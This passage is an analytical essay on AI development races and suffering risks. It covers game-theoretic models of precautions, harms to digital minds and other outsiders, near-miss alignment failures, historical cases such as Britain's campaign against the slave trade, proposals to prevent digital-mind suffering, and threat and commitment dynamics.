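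Two countries that fear the outcome equally may also behave differently if one is ahead. If one country has a capability lead of 0.3 and uncertainty is 0.1, the leader pauses even when C is zero, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.9. Below that level, the laggard has an 18 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is a little under 3 percent, much lower than the 15 percent when both race, but the leader can't remove the remaining risk alone.

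A cruel ruler with lasting power over everyone might also harm the people who competed to build AI. But in most scenarios that researchers discuss, the victims are beings that take no part in the competition, such as digital laborers, simulated animals and wildlife on other planets, and the competitors might never share their fate.

### Harm that falls only on outsiders

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that giving every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster assumes that the disaster hurts all firms equally. That is a natural assumption for extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of digital slavery, where trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions. The assumption fits this case poorly because the technology might work exactly as its owner hoped.

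In the second variant, the AI always succeeds for the team that builds it first. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, however few precautions the winner took. A lack of precautions instead harms outsiders, with an expected harm of (1 − s)H, where H is the harm when there are no precautions. Each team has a concern weight w, which is the share of this harm it counts as its own loss, whichever team causes it.

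Per unit of safety given up, a team now gains e/µ from its better chance of winning. It wins with probability 1/n, and in that case it counts an extra loss of wH, so the cost is wH/n. Neither amount depends on how much safety the teams have already given up, so if one cut pays, the next one pays too. In the equilibrium where both teams choose the same level, they take complete precautions if

wH > en/µ

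and none if wH is smaller. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the threshold is about 1.33.

If H is 100 and w is 0.01, a team that gives up a unit of safety gains 0.67 and loses 0.5, so both teams drop every precaution. If w is 0.02, the loss rises to 1 and both take complete precautions. In the original model, the teams kept some precautions because an AI built with little care would probably fail, so winning with one was worth little. Here winning is worth the same however little care the teams take, so they don't have that reason to stop partway.

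The size of the harm affects the teams only through the product wH. If w is zero, raising H from 100 to a million changes neither their payoffs nor their choices. Stafford and Trager (2022) observe in *The IAEA Solution* that deploying new technologies often brings private benefits and broadly distributed risks. When the risk falls entirely on others, it restrains a team only if the team takes it into account, out of sympathy or because the law requires it.

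If players do care a little, a larger harm makes restraint easier. With H at a million, the threshold for w is only 1.33 in a million. But this assumes that concern grows in proportion to the harm, so that a player minds a million miserable beings a thousand times as much as a thousand. If instead no amount of outsiders' suffering bothers a team more than losing the race does, wH can never exceed 1, and the teams take no precautions however large the harm is. I expect real governments and companies to be closer to the second case.

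Adding competitors also raises the threshold, for the same reason that it lowers safety in the original model. With five teams the threshold is 3.33, so at H = 100 each team's concern weight must exceed 0.033.

The outcome also depends on whether teams mind all suffering or only the suffering they cause themselves. If each team minds only the suffering it causes, then with w = 0.01 and H = 100, a winner's payoff is 1 − (1 − s) = s and a loser's is 0. These are the payoffs of the original model, so both teams choose a safety level of 0.75. Teams that mind suffering whoever causes it choose 0, and so do more harm. Each has less reason to hold back, because it expects its rival to cause just as much suffering if the rival wins.

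Concern for all suffering does give the teams a reason to negotiate. When w is 0.01 and neither team takes precautions, each expects a payoff of 0.5 from the race and counts a loss of 1, for a total of −0.5. If both took complete precautions, each would still win half the time, for a total of 0.5. Both would therefore welcome an enforceable agreement, even though neither would take precautions alone. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, and it arises for any w above zero as long as wH is below the threshold. In practice, precautions also delay the benefits for everyone, so teams with very little concern might still prefer that neither take them.

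Outsiders can be protected without making anyone care about them. Bova and colleagues mention that a disaster might lead to a complete ban on the technology. If mistreating digital minds reliably led to such a ban, the winner would lose its prize and the race would resemble the original one, with a safety level of 0.75 even at w = 0. Outsiders also benefit when the same failure would ruin the players, because even a small concern weight then adds to D. At H = 100, a w of 0.002 makes D equal to 0.2 and cuts the risk to 10 percent, whereas a w of 0.01 had no effect when the prize was secure.

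### Preferring disaster to a rival's success

The third variant returns to the original payoffs but raises enmity above 1, so a team would rather see a disaster than see its rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but say it is beyond the scope of their paper. Such a preference seems extreme if the disaster is extinction. It is easier to imagine if the players could survive the disaster, or if a team believed that its rival would use a working AI to create something worse than extinction.

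When no capabilities are known, the formula s = µ/(en) still holds. Raising enmity (e) from 1 to 2 cuts safety (s) from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the risk of disaster from 25 to 62.5 percent. At e = 3, the risk is 75 percent.

The larger change is that the teams may have no reason to agree on safety. At e = 2, a team gets 1 if it succeeds and −1 if its rival does. A perfectly safe race between equals is then worth 0 to each team on average, the same as certain disaster. When e is above 2, both teams would prefer certain disaster to such a race, so neither would want an agreement that makes both more careful. Each still takes some precautions, because it wants its own AI to work if it wins.

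Public information limits the risk that hatred adds. If the leader has a capability advantage of ∆ and chooses a safety level no higher than ∆, its rival cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader already chose a safety level of ∆ at e = 1, so additional hatred makes no difference, and the risk stays at about 52 percent. Ignorance was much safer than public information at e = 1, but at e = 2 it is more dangerous, with a risk of 62.5 percent.

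Fear of suffering can therefore make a race safer, if teams fear the suffering their own failed AI would cause (a high D), or more dangerous, if they fear what a rival would do with a successful AI (a high e). Combining the formulas gives s = µ(1 + D)/(en), so when e = 2, D must be 1 to restore the original safety level of 0.75. Warning a government about cruel uses of AI might raise either number, and the effect on the race depends on whether the government sees itself or its enemy as the likely culprit.

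### Less extinction, more suffering

In the models so far, each team chooses a single level of safety, but real precautions have different purposes. Testing whether an AI will obey its operators might prevent extinction without showing whether the digital minds it employs are miserable.

We can add this to the model by letting each team choose two safety levels, one against extinction and one against outsiders' suffering, both of which slow it down. If the teams don't care about outsiders, they set safety against extinction at 0.75, as before, and safety against suffering at 0. The risk of extinction is then 25 percent, and in the other 75 percent of cases outsiders suffer the full harm H. If the teams' concern for outsiders is above the threshold of 1.33, they set safety against suffering at 1 and leave safety against extinction at 0.75.

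A weaker concern for outsiders can backfire by making the teams take fewer precautions against extinction. With H = 100 and w = 0.005, the teams still take no precautions for outsiders, but each counts a loss of 0.5 if anyone's AI succeeds. A team therefore values its own success at 0.5 and its rival's at −0.5, while extinction is worth 0 because the outsiders never come into existence. Relative to the value of winning, this is an enmity of 2, and the teams' precautions against extinction fall to 0.375.

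Even without such perverse incentives, reducing extinction risk can increase suffering risk because survival becomes more likely. For example, if 2 percent of surviving futures contain mass suffering and no extinction futures do, a policy that cuts extinction risk from 50 to 20 percent would raise suffering risk from 1.0 percent (2 percent of 50 percent) to 1.6 percent (2 percent of 80 percent).

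Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the suffering would be. Let a good future be worth 1, extinction 0 and a future of mass suffering −K. The policy raises the chance of a good future from 49 to 78.4 percent and the chance of mass suffering by 0.6 percentage points, so it is worth adopting if K is less than 49. Many people would accept that trade, but DiGiovanni describes views, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, on which no amount of happiness can justify adding intense suffering. Someone with such a view would reject the policy if these were its only effects.

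A policy that makes the race safer may also reduce the 2 percent share of surviving futures with mass suffering. A treaty that cuts extinction risk by slowing the race would also give developers more time to learn whether their systems can suffer and how to design ones that don't. The suffering risk falls overall if that share drops below 1.25 percent. DiGiovanni gives some support for this view, arguing that solving the technical problems of alignment (making AI do what its designers intend) would put decision-makers in a better position to deliberate about questions such as how to settle space. But DiGiovanni also warns that people whose AI obeys them might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without doing much about serious suffering in it.

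The assumption that extinction prevents mass suffering is also doubtful, since an AI that had killed everyone might still simulate suffering minds. If 1 percent of extinction futures contained mass suffering, the policy would raise the total risk of mass suffering from 1.5 to 1.8 percent, half the increase in the first calculation. If 2 percent did, the total would stay at 2 percent. If 4 percent did, the policy would lower the total from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. With everything else fixed, preventing extinction adds to suffering risk only if mass suffering is more likely when humanity survives than when AI replaces it.

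Researchers disagree about how large these percentages should be. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni thinks the worst suffering risks are much less likely, and mentions two reasons to expect suffering risks in general to be very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than suffering. The second reason is stronger against deliberate cruelty than against suffering as a by-product, because the latter requires only that the agent not care. The examples above show what follows from a given percentage but don't help in choosing one.

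### Near misses

The trade-off is sharpest for near misses, where an AI's values are almost right. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which might kill everyone for their atoms but places no value on causing pain. As DiGiovanni explains, training that almost succeeds in giving an AI human values makes suffering matter to its goals, and an error could then lead it to seek more suffering instead of less.

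Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes two hypothetical AI failures. In SignFlip, an AI has a perfect numerical measure of what humans value, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI minimizes the number it should maximize. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it has a slightly mistaken idea of a happy mind and creates minds with severe mental illness. SignFlip would be far worse per mind, because the AI would be trying to produce the worst outcome instead of causing a bad one by accident.

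The two examples belong to different variants of the race. SignFlip would torment the racers along with everyone else, so it gives them a high D and a selfish reason to be careful. The victims in MisconfiguredMinds would mostly be new beings with no say in the race, and developers who don't count their suffering have no reason to slow down for them.

Reversed signs happen in real software. DiGiovanni cites a language model that OpenAI meant to steer away from outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made the training reward those outputs instead. Tomasik gives a human example from the 2016 US presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign replied that a hacker's email was "legitimate" and later said he had meant "illegitimate". This mistake did damage that a gibberish reply would not have done.

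These cases make the mechanism credible, but they provide little evidence of how probable it is in a system powerful enough to cause astronomical suffering. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example that is hopefully unrealistic, and suggests safeguards such as error-correcting memory, sanity checks and having independent teams specify the AI's goals. Those measures would probably catch a simple sign error, but a racing team might skip them. They would also do less against a subtle misconception of happiness, which several teams could share.

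Tomasik argues that even a small probability of a sign flip matters because far more suffering is possible than exists. If the future would by default contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, giving an AI a concern for suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a sign flip could produce the whole amount. On this simple calculation, trying to instill the concern does more harm than good in expectation if it creates a chance of a sign flip greater than one in a million. Tomasik chose the millionth for illustration and doesn't claim to know whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. The calculation also treats the probability of a sign flip as fixed, although better engineering could reduce it.

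The same concern applies to partial progress on alignment. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be far from human values, so there would be almost no near-miss risk. With perfect alignment, there would be none. The risk must peak somewhere between, so more research increases it before the peak and decreases it after. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at tax rates of 0 or 100 percent.

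In a race, a large reduction in extinction risk can come with almost no change in near-miss risk, or even an increase. Suppose near-miss risk is 4s(1 − s) percent, which peaks at 1 percent when s is 0.5. Going from five teams to two in the original model raises s from 0.3 to 0.75 and cuts extinction risk from 70 to 25 percent, but it cuts near-miss risk only from 0.84 to 0.75 percent. If competition were fiercer at the start, with s at 0.1, raising s to 0.3 would more than double near-miss risk, from 0.36 to 0.84 percent. The formula is invented for illustration, and nobody knows where on the real curve developers are now.

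Even on the rising side of the curve, near-miss risk is only part of the total. Tomasik is unsure whether near-miss AIs would cause more suffering than indifferent ones. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer would be willing to simulate creatures in unbearable pain if that helped it plan. Some near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience and create fewer sentient minds than a fully aligned AI would. The case for thinking near misses are especially dangerous therefore rests mostly on outcomes like SignFlip, which could account for most of the expected harm even if they are very unlikely.

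DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is probably not a reliable way to reduce suffering risks, partly because of near misses and partly because malevolent people could use an AI that obeys them. Doing less alignment work would be a poor response, since an uncontrolled AI might also cause vast suffering and could kill everyone. Both DiGiovanni and Tomasik favor research specifically on preventing near misses. One idea is to avoid giving an AI goals that a small error could turn into the goal of causing the worst outcomes, so that the results are less terrible if alignment fails.

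## When the victims are not parties to the competition

A team that is afraid of losing a race is likely to neglect research on near misses. The teams could remedy this by agreeing to slow down together. Such an agreement can leave every player better off, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone else. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police have too little evidence to convict either of two suspects of a serious crime, so they offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. As Tomasik (2013) notes in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, the police benefit if the prisoners defect. Similarly, price competition lowers companies' profits but benefits their customers, and antitrust laws are designed to preserve it.

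### Why coordination may not help outsiders

The argument's first premise is that players accept an agreement only if each expects to do better with it than without it, by its own standards. The second is that the victims of incidental suffering risks cannot influence the terms, because they cannot bargain, vote or retaliate. An agreement therefore protects the victims only if some player cares about them or if protecting them happens to serve the players. Otherwise, ending the race may not help them, since a cartel may treat them as badly as its members did when they were rivals.

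Suppose several firms rent out digital workers that can suffer. Each worker costs 4 to run, and if the firms offer Q million workers, customers will pay 10 − Q for each. Competition drives the price down to 4, at which the firms rent out 6 million workers and make no profit. If they form a cartel, they earn the most by offering 3 million at a price of 7, for a profit of 9 million. Now suppose workers that don't suffer cost 5 each to run. If only one competing firm switched to them, it would lose 1 on each. The cartel could switch and still earn 6.25 million, but if it cares only about profit, it won't, because its profit would fall by 2.75 million.

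The cartel does reduce total suffering, because only half as many workers now exist. This is a side effect of keeping prices high, and other kinds of coordination could increase it. If the United States and China agreed to stop sabotaging each other in Root's game, for example, both could run more digital workers than before.

Similarly, a hasty AI race makes the competing nations worse off, but Tomasik raises the possibility that it benefits the unsafe AIs it produces, if their preferences matter morally. Tomasik still thinks that going more slowly would leave room to reduce suffering. The cartel example partly supports this, because a cartel has profit to spend on kindness and competing firms don't, though the cartel also needs a motive to spend it.

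The amount of concern needed to protect outsiders depends on whether the teams are racing. In the earlier variant where an AI harms only outsiders, two rival teams take complete precautions if wH is above 1.33, where H is the harm to outsiders and w is the weight the teams give it. Suppose that precautions also reduce everyone's payoff by k because they delay the benefits of AI. The threshold then rises to 1.33 + k for the rivals, but falls to k if they merge, because the merged team has no competitor. When k is 0.1 and H is 100, w must be above 0.0143 for the rivals but only above 0.001 for the merged team. Ending the race protects outsiders if w is between those two values, but if w is lower, outsiders suffer whether or not the teams merge.

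The premise that victims have no influence is true of farm animals and of minds that don't exist yet. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, observes that future self-conscious machines are not represented in any country's political process. The premise was less true of enslaved people. A revolt that began in 1791 took Haiti out of the slave economy, and in 1832 the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned Parliament that the colonies would face civil war if slavery continued.

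Victims who can't act for themselves may still have advocates who vote. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, argues that a democratic vote among humans cannot legitimize the suffering of machines, because the machines take no part in the vote. That seems right about legitimacy. Whether advocates can get better treatment for outsiders is a separate question, on which there is some historical evidence.

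### Farm animals and the race to cut costs

In 1958 the economist Willard Cochrane compared farming to a treadmill. The first farmers to adopt a cheaper method earn more. As others copy them, output rises and the price falls, until the remaining farmers must also adopt the method or quit. If the cheaper method is to crowd more animals into a building, competition spreads it even among farmers who dislike it.

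According to the National Chicken Council, a US industry group, an American meat chicken in 1925 took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds and ate 4.7 pounds of feed for every pound it gained. A modern one reaches about 6.5 pounds in about 47 days, on less than 2 pounds of feed per pound gained. Mortality fell from 18 percent to about 5 percent over the same period. Competition rewards farmers for keeping birds alive, since a dead bird is a loss. It rewards them much less for preventing the leg problems that come with fast growth, because a lame bird can still reach its selling weight.

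A law can raise the standard for every farmer in one place, but farmers elsewhere may then undercut them. In 2008 Californians voted for roomier housing for hens, but the measure covered only farms in the state. Cheaper eggs from caged hens in other states could have replaced Californian ones, so in 2010 legislators extended the rule to all eggs sold in California. Both rules took effect in 2015. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk later estimated that by July 2016 California's hen numbers and egg production were each about 35 percent lower than they would have been without the rules. Shoppers in the markets they studied paid about 33 percent more per dozen at first, but only about 9 percent more in the last six months of the study.

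California's voters passed Proposition 12 in 2018 with about 63 percent of the vote. It required cage-free housing for hens and set similar rules for pork and veal. Pork producers, most of whom are in other states, sued to stop it, and the US Supreme Court ruled against them in 2023. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture estimated that the law raised prices for the affected cuts of pork by about 20 percent.

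Many of the people who voted for these laws presumably bought the cheapest eggs before the laws passed. They were not necessarily hypocrites, because a shopper who pays extra alone hardly changes how hens live, while a law makes everyone pay and changes the lives of millions of hens. Teams with a little concern for outsiders faced the same Prisoner's Dilemma. California could enforce a solution partly because outside producers didn't want to lose its nearly 40 million consumers. But a farmer elsewhere can still keep other hens in cages and sell their eggs in states without such a law.

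### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

A state sometimes accepts large losses to help outsiders even while its competitors refuse to. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade as the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Britain had a lot to lose, since its ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805 and 1806. Parliament still abolished Britain's own slave trade in 1807, and the country spent the next sixty years trying to end the slave trade of other nations.

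Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British people died, most of them from disease. For comparison, untied development aid from OECD members, which are mostly rich countries, averaged 0.23 percent of national product from 1975 to 1996. The diplomacy, courts and naval patrols cost Britain only 0.05 percent a year. Most of the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices. Any estimate of lost trade depends on what would have happened without abolition, so the total is much less certain than the naval budget. The items that Kaufmann and Pape list also add up to slightly more than their total.

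Much of the trade that Britain gave up went to its rivals. In the first 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. Britain negotiated treaties that allowed each side to search the other's ships for slaves, but it never signed one with every seafaring nation, and slavers escaped by changing flags. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but the French public grew angry about them, and Britain had to accept their suspension in 1845. From 1811 to 1850, ships still carried an average of 525,000 enslaved people across the Atlantic per decade, compared with 771,000 who arrived in the 1790s.

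Britain also used force. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845, and fought a short war against Brazil in 1850. Brazil started enforcing its ban on slave imports that year, and Cuba followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the network of treaties as one of the first international treaty regimes, founded on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian norm by military means if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly and not expect easy solutions from the alternatives. The precedent is of limited use for a race between great powers, because no state could safely coerce a nuclear-armed rival the way Britain coerced Brazil.

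Britain once had something like California's rule on outside eggs. Duties on foreign sugar protected sugar grown by free workers in British colonies. The duties cost British consumers £5 million to £5.5 million a year from 1835 to 1846. Parliament then equalized the duties, so Britons could buy cheaper slave-grown sugar while their navy continued to chase slave ships.

Concern for Africans explains only part of Britain's persistence. In Kaufmann and Pape's account, the core of the movement came from Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corrupt order that oppressed them at home, and many believed that God would punish England for tolerating it. In the terms of the race models, this belief made a harm to outsiders a danger to the players too, so it raised D, the loss the players expect to suffer themselves, as well as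 w.

The Dissenters also had electoral power. They made up an estimated 21 percent of the electorate after the reform of 1832 and often held the balance between the main parties. Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargains between politicians and moral activists "saintly logrolls". The Marginal Revolution blog post *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan, who examined votes on whether to end the naval patrols and found that ideology was the dominant reason for supporting the patrols. The two accounts are compatible, because coalition politics can explain how a minority got its program adopted, and principle can explain why individual members refused to abandon it.

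This is a single case, and Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most extreme they could find. They suspect that societies will almost never sacrifice so much solely to benefit foreigners, and that such efforts are most likely as part of a program of domestic reform. They also question whether sharing the burden helps. When many states contribute, each asks whether it is contributing more than its share, whereas a state acting alone may take pride in setting an example. If they are right, advocates for digital minds may do best by allying with people who want to slow AI down for humans' sake.

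### A moratorium on artificial sentience

Digital minds could be worse off than farm animals or enslaved people, because nobody can yet tell whether a given system suffers and because copying one may cost almost nothing. Dung imagines a chatbot that suffers whenever a conversation turns to an unpleasant topic, which would add up to enormous suffering across all its conversations. Knowing that digital minds suffer might not be enough to prevent this, since people kept slaves and still run factory farms despite knowing about the suffering.

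Metzinger proposes a global ban, lasting until 2050, on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. There is no good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering is apart from the hardware it runs on, so nobody can calculate the risk. Research on these questions would continue, and its results could end the ban early or extend it. Metzinger admits that the same research might lead to the first artificial suffering.

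In *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, Krzanowski (2024) calls this argument unsound as it stands because it makes a category error. Krzanowski defines the kind of consciousness that would attract AI developers as a set of cognitive capacities. If a machine could have all of these without feeling anything, developers could have what they want and there would be no suffering to prevent. But nobody knows whether that is possible, and Metzinger bases his case for waiting on this ignorance.

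In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Elmore goes further and argues for stopping the development of more advanced AI in general. Elmore directs the advocacy group PauseAI US and formerly researched the welfare of wild animals. A biologist can reasonably guess what hurts another animal because its brain and ours share an evolutionary history. Language models don't share that history, so if they have experiences, a model giving a cheerful answer might be feeling pleasure, pain or something unrelated to its words.

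One objection is that a moratorium prevents good lives as well as bad ones. In the discussion of Elmore's essay, a commenter argues that classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, should worry about this. A long ban might also make a culture too cautious to create happy minds even once people knew how. Elmore replies that it is wrong to create a being that will suffer, but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one.

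People who reject this asymmetry might still accept a temporary ban. If digital minds would otherwise exist for 10,000 years, a 25-year ban would lose only 0.25 percent of that time. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the remaining years by slightly more than that. This calculation leaves out the benefits that humans would miss in the meantime, such as earlier cures for diseases, and it fails if the ban becomes permanent.

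Another commenter points out that pausing the development of larger models might lead people to run many more copies of smaller ones. If the smaller ones suffer too, the pause could increase total suffering, much as replacing beef with chicken means killing more animals. Elmore accepts that this could happen but thinks the extra time to learn about these systems matters more.

The race itself is another obstacle. Dung (2023) assumed that a general moratorium on AI research was infeasible because the United States, China and other countries had strong economic and geopolitical reasons to continue. Dung instead recommended weighting an AI's interests by the probability that it is sentient, so that if the probability is 50 percent, its suffering counts half as much as that of a being known to be sentient. Policymakers can then rank policies by how much expected suffering they prevent and choose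 the best feasible one.

Uncertainty about whether AIs are sentient makes racers less careful than they would be if they were sure the AIs could suffer. A team that thinks its AIs have a 10 percent chance of being sentient counts only a tenth of the possible harm, so it would have to give AI suffering ten times the weight to choose the same precautions as a team that is certain.

Metzinger's ban is narrower than a general moratorium, which should make it easier to agree on. But if sentience tends to come with advanced capabilities, banning sentience means giving up those capabilities too, and competing states would have the same reasons to refuse the ban as they would a general moratorium.

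### Prevention without a ban

Saad (2026), in *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban on the creation of digital minds?*, thinks that many people dismiss prevention because they wrongly assume it requires a ban, perhaps a universal one. Vaccines are valuable even when they don't stop every infection, and a policy could likewise greatly reduce the number of mistreated digital minds without reducing it to zero. Saad's proposals target moral patiency markers, which are observable features that raise the probability that a system is a moral patient. Examples are having a body, continuing to learn after training, and certain kinds of recurrent processing, in which signals loop back through the system.

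Companies could adopt a tie-breaking rule: employees choosing between two equally promising research directions would pick the one likely to produce fewer markers. The rule would not slow a company down in a race, so even a company with very little concern for digital minds might agree to it. Because it only breaks ties, it has no effect when the direction with more markers is also the faster one. Saad would also like leading companies to spend 0.01 percent of their AI research budgets on prevention, such as detecting a marker as it forms during training and adjusting the training to stop it. As far as Saad knows, nobody currently spends anything on this.

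Governments could change the payoffs directly. Saad suggests a tax that rises with the probability that a model is a moral patient, and perhaps with the number of copies in use and the severity of the possible harm. Such a tax is the standard economic remedy for an externality. Governments could also make developers liable for mistreating digital minds and require them to carry insurance. Penalties could start near zero while regulators learn how to assess systems, because developers who expect higher penalties later would already have a reason to change their designs.

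In the variant where AI harms only outsiders, suppose the winner must pay a tax that rises from 0 with complete precautions to 1.5 with none. Two teams that don't care about outsiders then both take complete precautions, because the tax is above the threshold of 1.33. But if only one team's government imposes the tax, the untaxed team takes no precautions. The taxed team does best with a safety level of about 0.72, which slows it down so much that it wins only about 13 percent of the time. In the other 87 percent of cases, outsiders suffer the full harm. A government could reduce this problem as California did, by taxing every model sold in its market wherever the developer is based. That tax would not apply to a military system that its owner never sells.

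Saad's other proposals would make it harder to release models with more markers. A developer could release a model with few markers right after a basic evaluation. A model with more markers would need further evaluations, and above some higher probability the developer would need a license. To get one, it might have to let the model leave interactions, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and interview the model about its welfare. The developer might also have to log and report how people treat the model after release. Some companies would avoid these requirements by designing systems without the markers, and the others would have to provide at least some protection.

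Saad concedes that none of the taxes, subsidies or liability rules is politically realistic today but thinks they have better prospects than a ban if digital minds become a mainstream concern. Prevention could also appeal to people who want slower or safer AI for humanity's sake, whereas a campaign for AI rights might provoke them. The resulting coalition would be similar to the one that sustained Britain's campaign.

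### What it costs to avoid the markers

Whether developers would accept any of this depends heavily on how much performance they lose by leaving the markers out. Even a tie-breaking rule is enough if they lose nothing, but if they lose a lot, each developer has the same reason to cheat as in any other race.

Saad gives two reasons to think that avoiding a given marker may require little sacrifice. AI developers improve on what already works instead of comparing every possible design before each step. Once the industry has built its chips and software around one approach, switching is also expensive, so designs that are not the best can last for a long time. This makes it plausible that a marker's spread depends partly on accident and that a small intervention could prevent it. But the same switching costs would protect designs with markers if those became standard first, so the argument supports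 acting early and suggests that later efforts would be less likely to succeed.

Saad's other reason is that a feature without moral significance might do the same job as a marker. An external memory, for example, might replace some of the benefits of continual learning. The substitute need not be equally good, as long as something else is holding progress back. Saad compares this to a builder choosing between two kinds of cement for a skyscraper. One sets faster, but if the project is waiting for contractors and inspections, the choice doesn't affect the finishing date. This is a good reply to the claim that every difference in design must affect competitiveness. But bottlenecks change, and once the contractors and inspectors speed up, the choice of cement will affect the finishing date.

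Some markers may also be valuable in themselves. Krzanowski notes that systems with consciousness-like cognitive capacities would arguably be better at many human tasks. Metzinger warns that artificial suffering will become commercially attractive as soon as it helps AI systems learn faster, for instance by giving them a motivation that they can't switch off. Neither they nor Saad have measured whether such an advantage exists. Saad mentions a remark by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that continual learning may not be necessary for enormous advances in AI. But it could still give a company an advantage, since many customers would probably prefer an assistant that learns on the job.

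Even a slight disadvantage can matter in a decisive race, where small differences in performance usually determine the winner. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a developer that gave up 0.1 of its score to avoid markers would still beat an otherwise equal rival almost half the time if luck dominated, but would almost never win a very decisive race. Saad's claim is therefore most plausible for markers that contribute little to performance, in races where small differences seldom decide the winner.

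A tax or license might also lead developers to hide markers instead of avoiding them. Saad wants measures against gaming from the start, since developers might exploit loopholes in the definitions or make the markers harder to detect. If hiding a marker is cheaper than designing a system without it, the tax could leave digital minds as badly off as before and harder to recognize.

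## Threats and commitment races

Saad's taxes, licenses and design rules target suffering that developers cause as a side effect. Vast suffering could also come from a conflict that both sides wanted to avoid, for example if one side carries out a threat because the other refused to give in. Both sides end up worse off than if they had made a deal, and the victims may be beings who had no part in the dispute.

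### Why rational opponents fight

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the now-standard explanations of why rational states go to war. War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's explanations address why states sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 10 to each of them. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 2. War is then worth 4 to A (0.6 × 10 − 2) and 2 to B (0.4 × 10 − 2). Any division that gives A more than 4 and less than 8 is better for both than fighting.

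Two rivals, A and B, may still fight if one of them has private information. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9, war is worth 7 to A, so it will reject an offer of 6 that B considers generous. A could tell B about the weapon, but it would make the same claim if it were bluffing. Showing B the weapon might let B prepare a defense.

Another obstacle is the inability to commit. Suppose A has no secret weapon, but both sides expect A's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. War would then be worth −1 to B, so B would have to give up the whole territory if A demanded it. A can promise not to demand it, but next year it will have no reason to keep the promise. B is therefore better off fighting now.

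Fearon's remaining explanation is that some stakes, such as a holy city, are hard to divide. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes one answer, simulated conflict, in which states agree to honor the result of a simulated war instead of waging a real one. If both states trust a simulator in which A wins 60 percent of the time, they can run it once and give the winner the territory. This is worth 6 to A and 4 to B on average, and both avoid the losses from fighting. But the loser must still hand over the territory, so the states face a commitment problem again. Private information and the inability to commit are therefore the more fundamental explanations.

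The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches suffering risks, thinks that the same obstacles could lead to war between advanced AI systems. It adds that AIs might mistake a false alarm for an attack. Soviet warning systems reported American missiles in 1983, and a disaster may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe them. Two AIs might also have made incompatible commitments. This could all happen between AIs that do exactly what their owners want, so alignment alone wouldn't prevent it. Intelligence might not prevent it either, because an opponent with something to hide may leave too little evidence for even a very capable AI to judge its resolve.

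Such a conflict could involve enormous suffering because a threat has to be aimed at something the target cares about. If the target cares about the welfare of digital minds, an enemy can threaten to create billions of miserable ones. In the earlier variants of the race, a high concern weight (w) for outsiders' suffering made players more careful. Here it also gives their opponents a reason to threaten outsiders, since such threats have no effect on a player whose w is zero.

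### A threat game

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 2 to it, which the target would lose by conceding. If the target refuses, the threatener can either drop the matter, in which case both get 0, or carry out the threat, in which case the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 10.

Without commitment, the threat is not credible. Once the target has refused, the threatener gets −1 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so it will drop the threat. The target can predict this, so it refuses.

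If the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, for instance by handing the decision to a machine that it can't switch off, the target must choose between losing 2 and losing 10. It concedes. But the target may have bound itself too, by committing to refuse whatever happens. If both have done so, the threatener carries out the threat even though neither side gains from it. The payoffs depend on who is committed, with the threatener's payoff first:

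| | Target not committed | Target committed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener not committed | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener committed | 2, −2 | −1, −10 |

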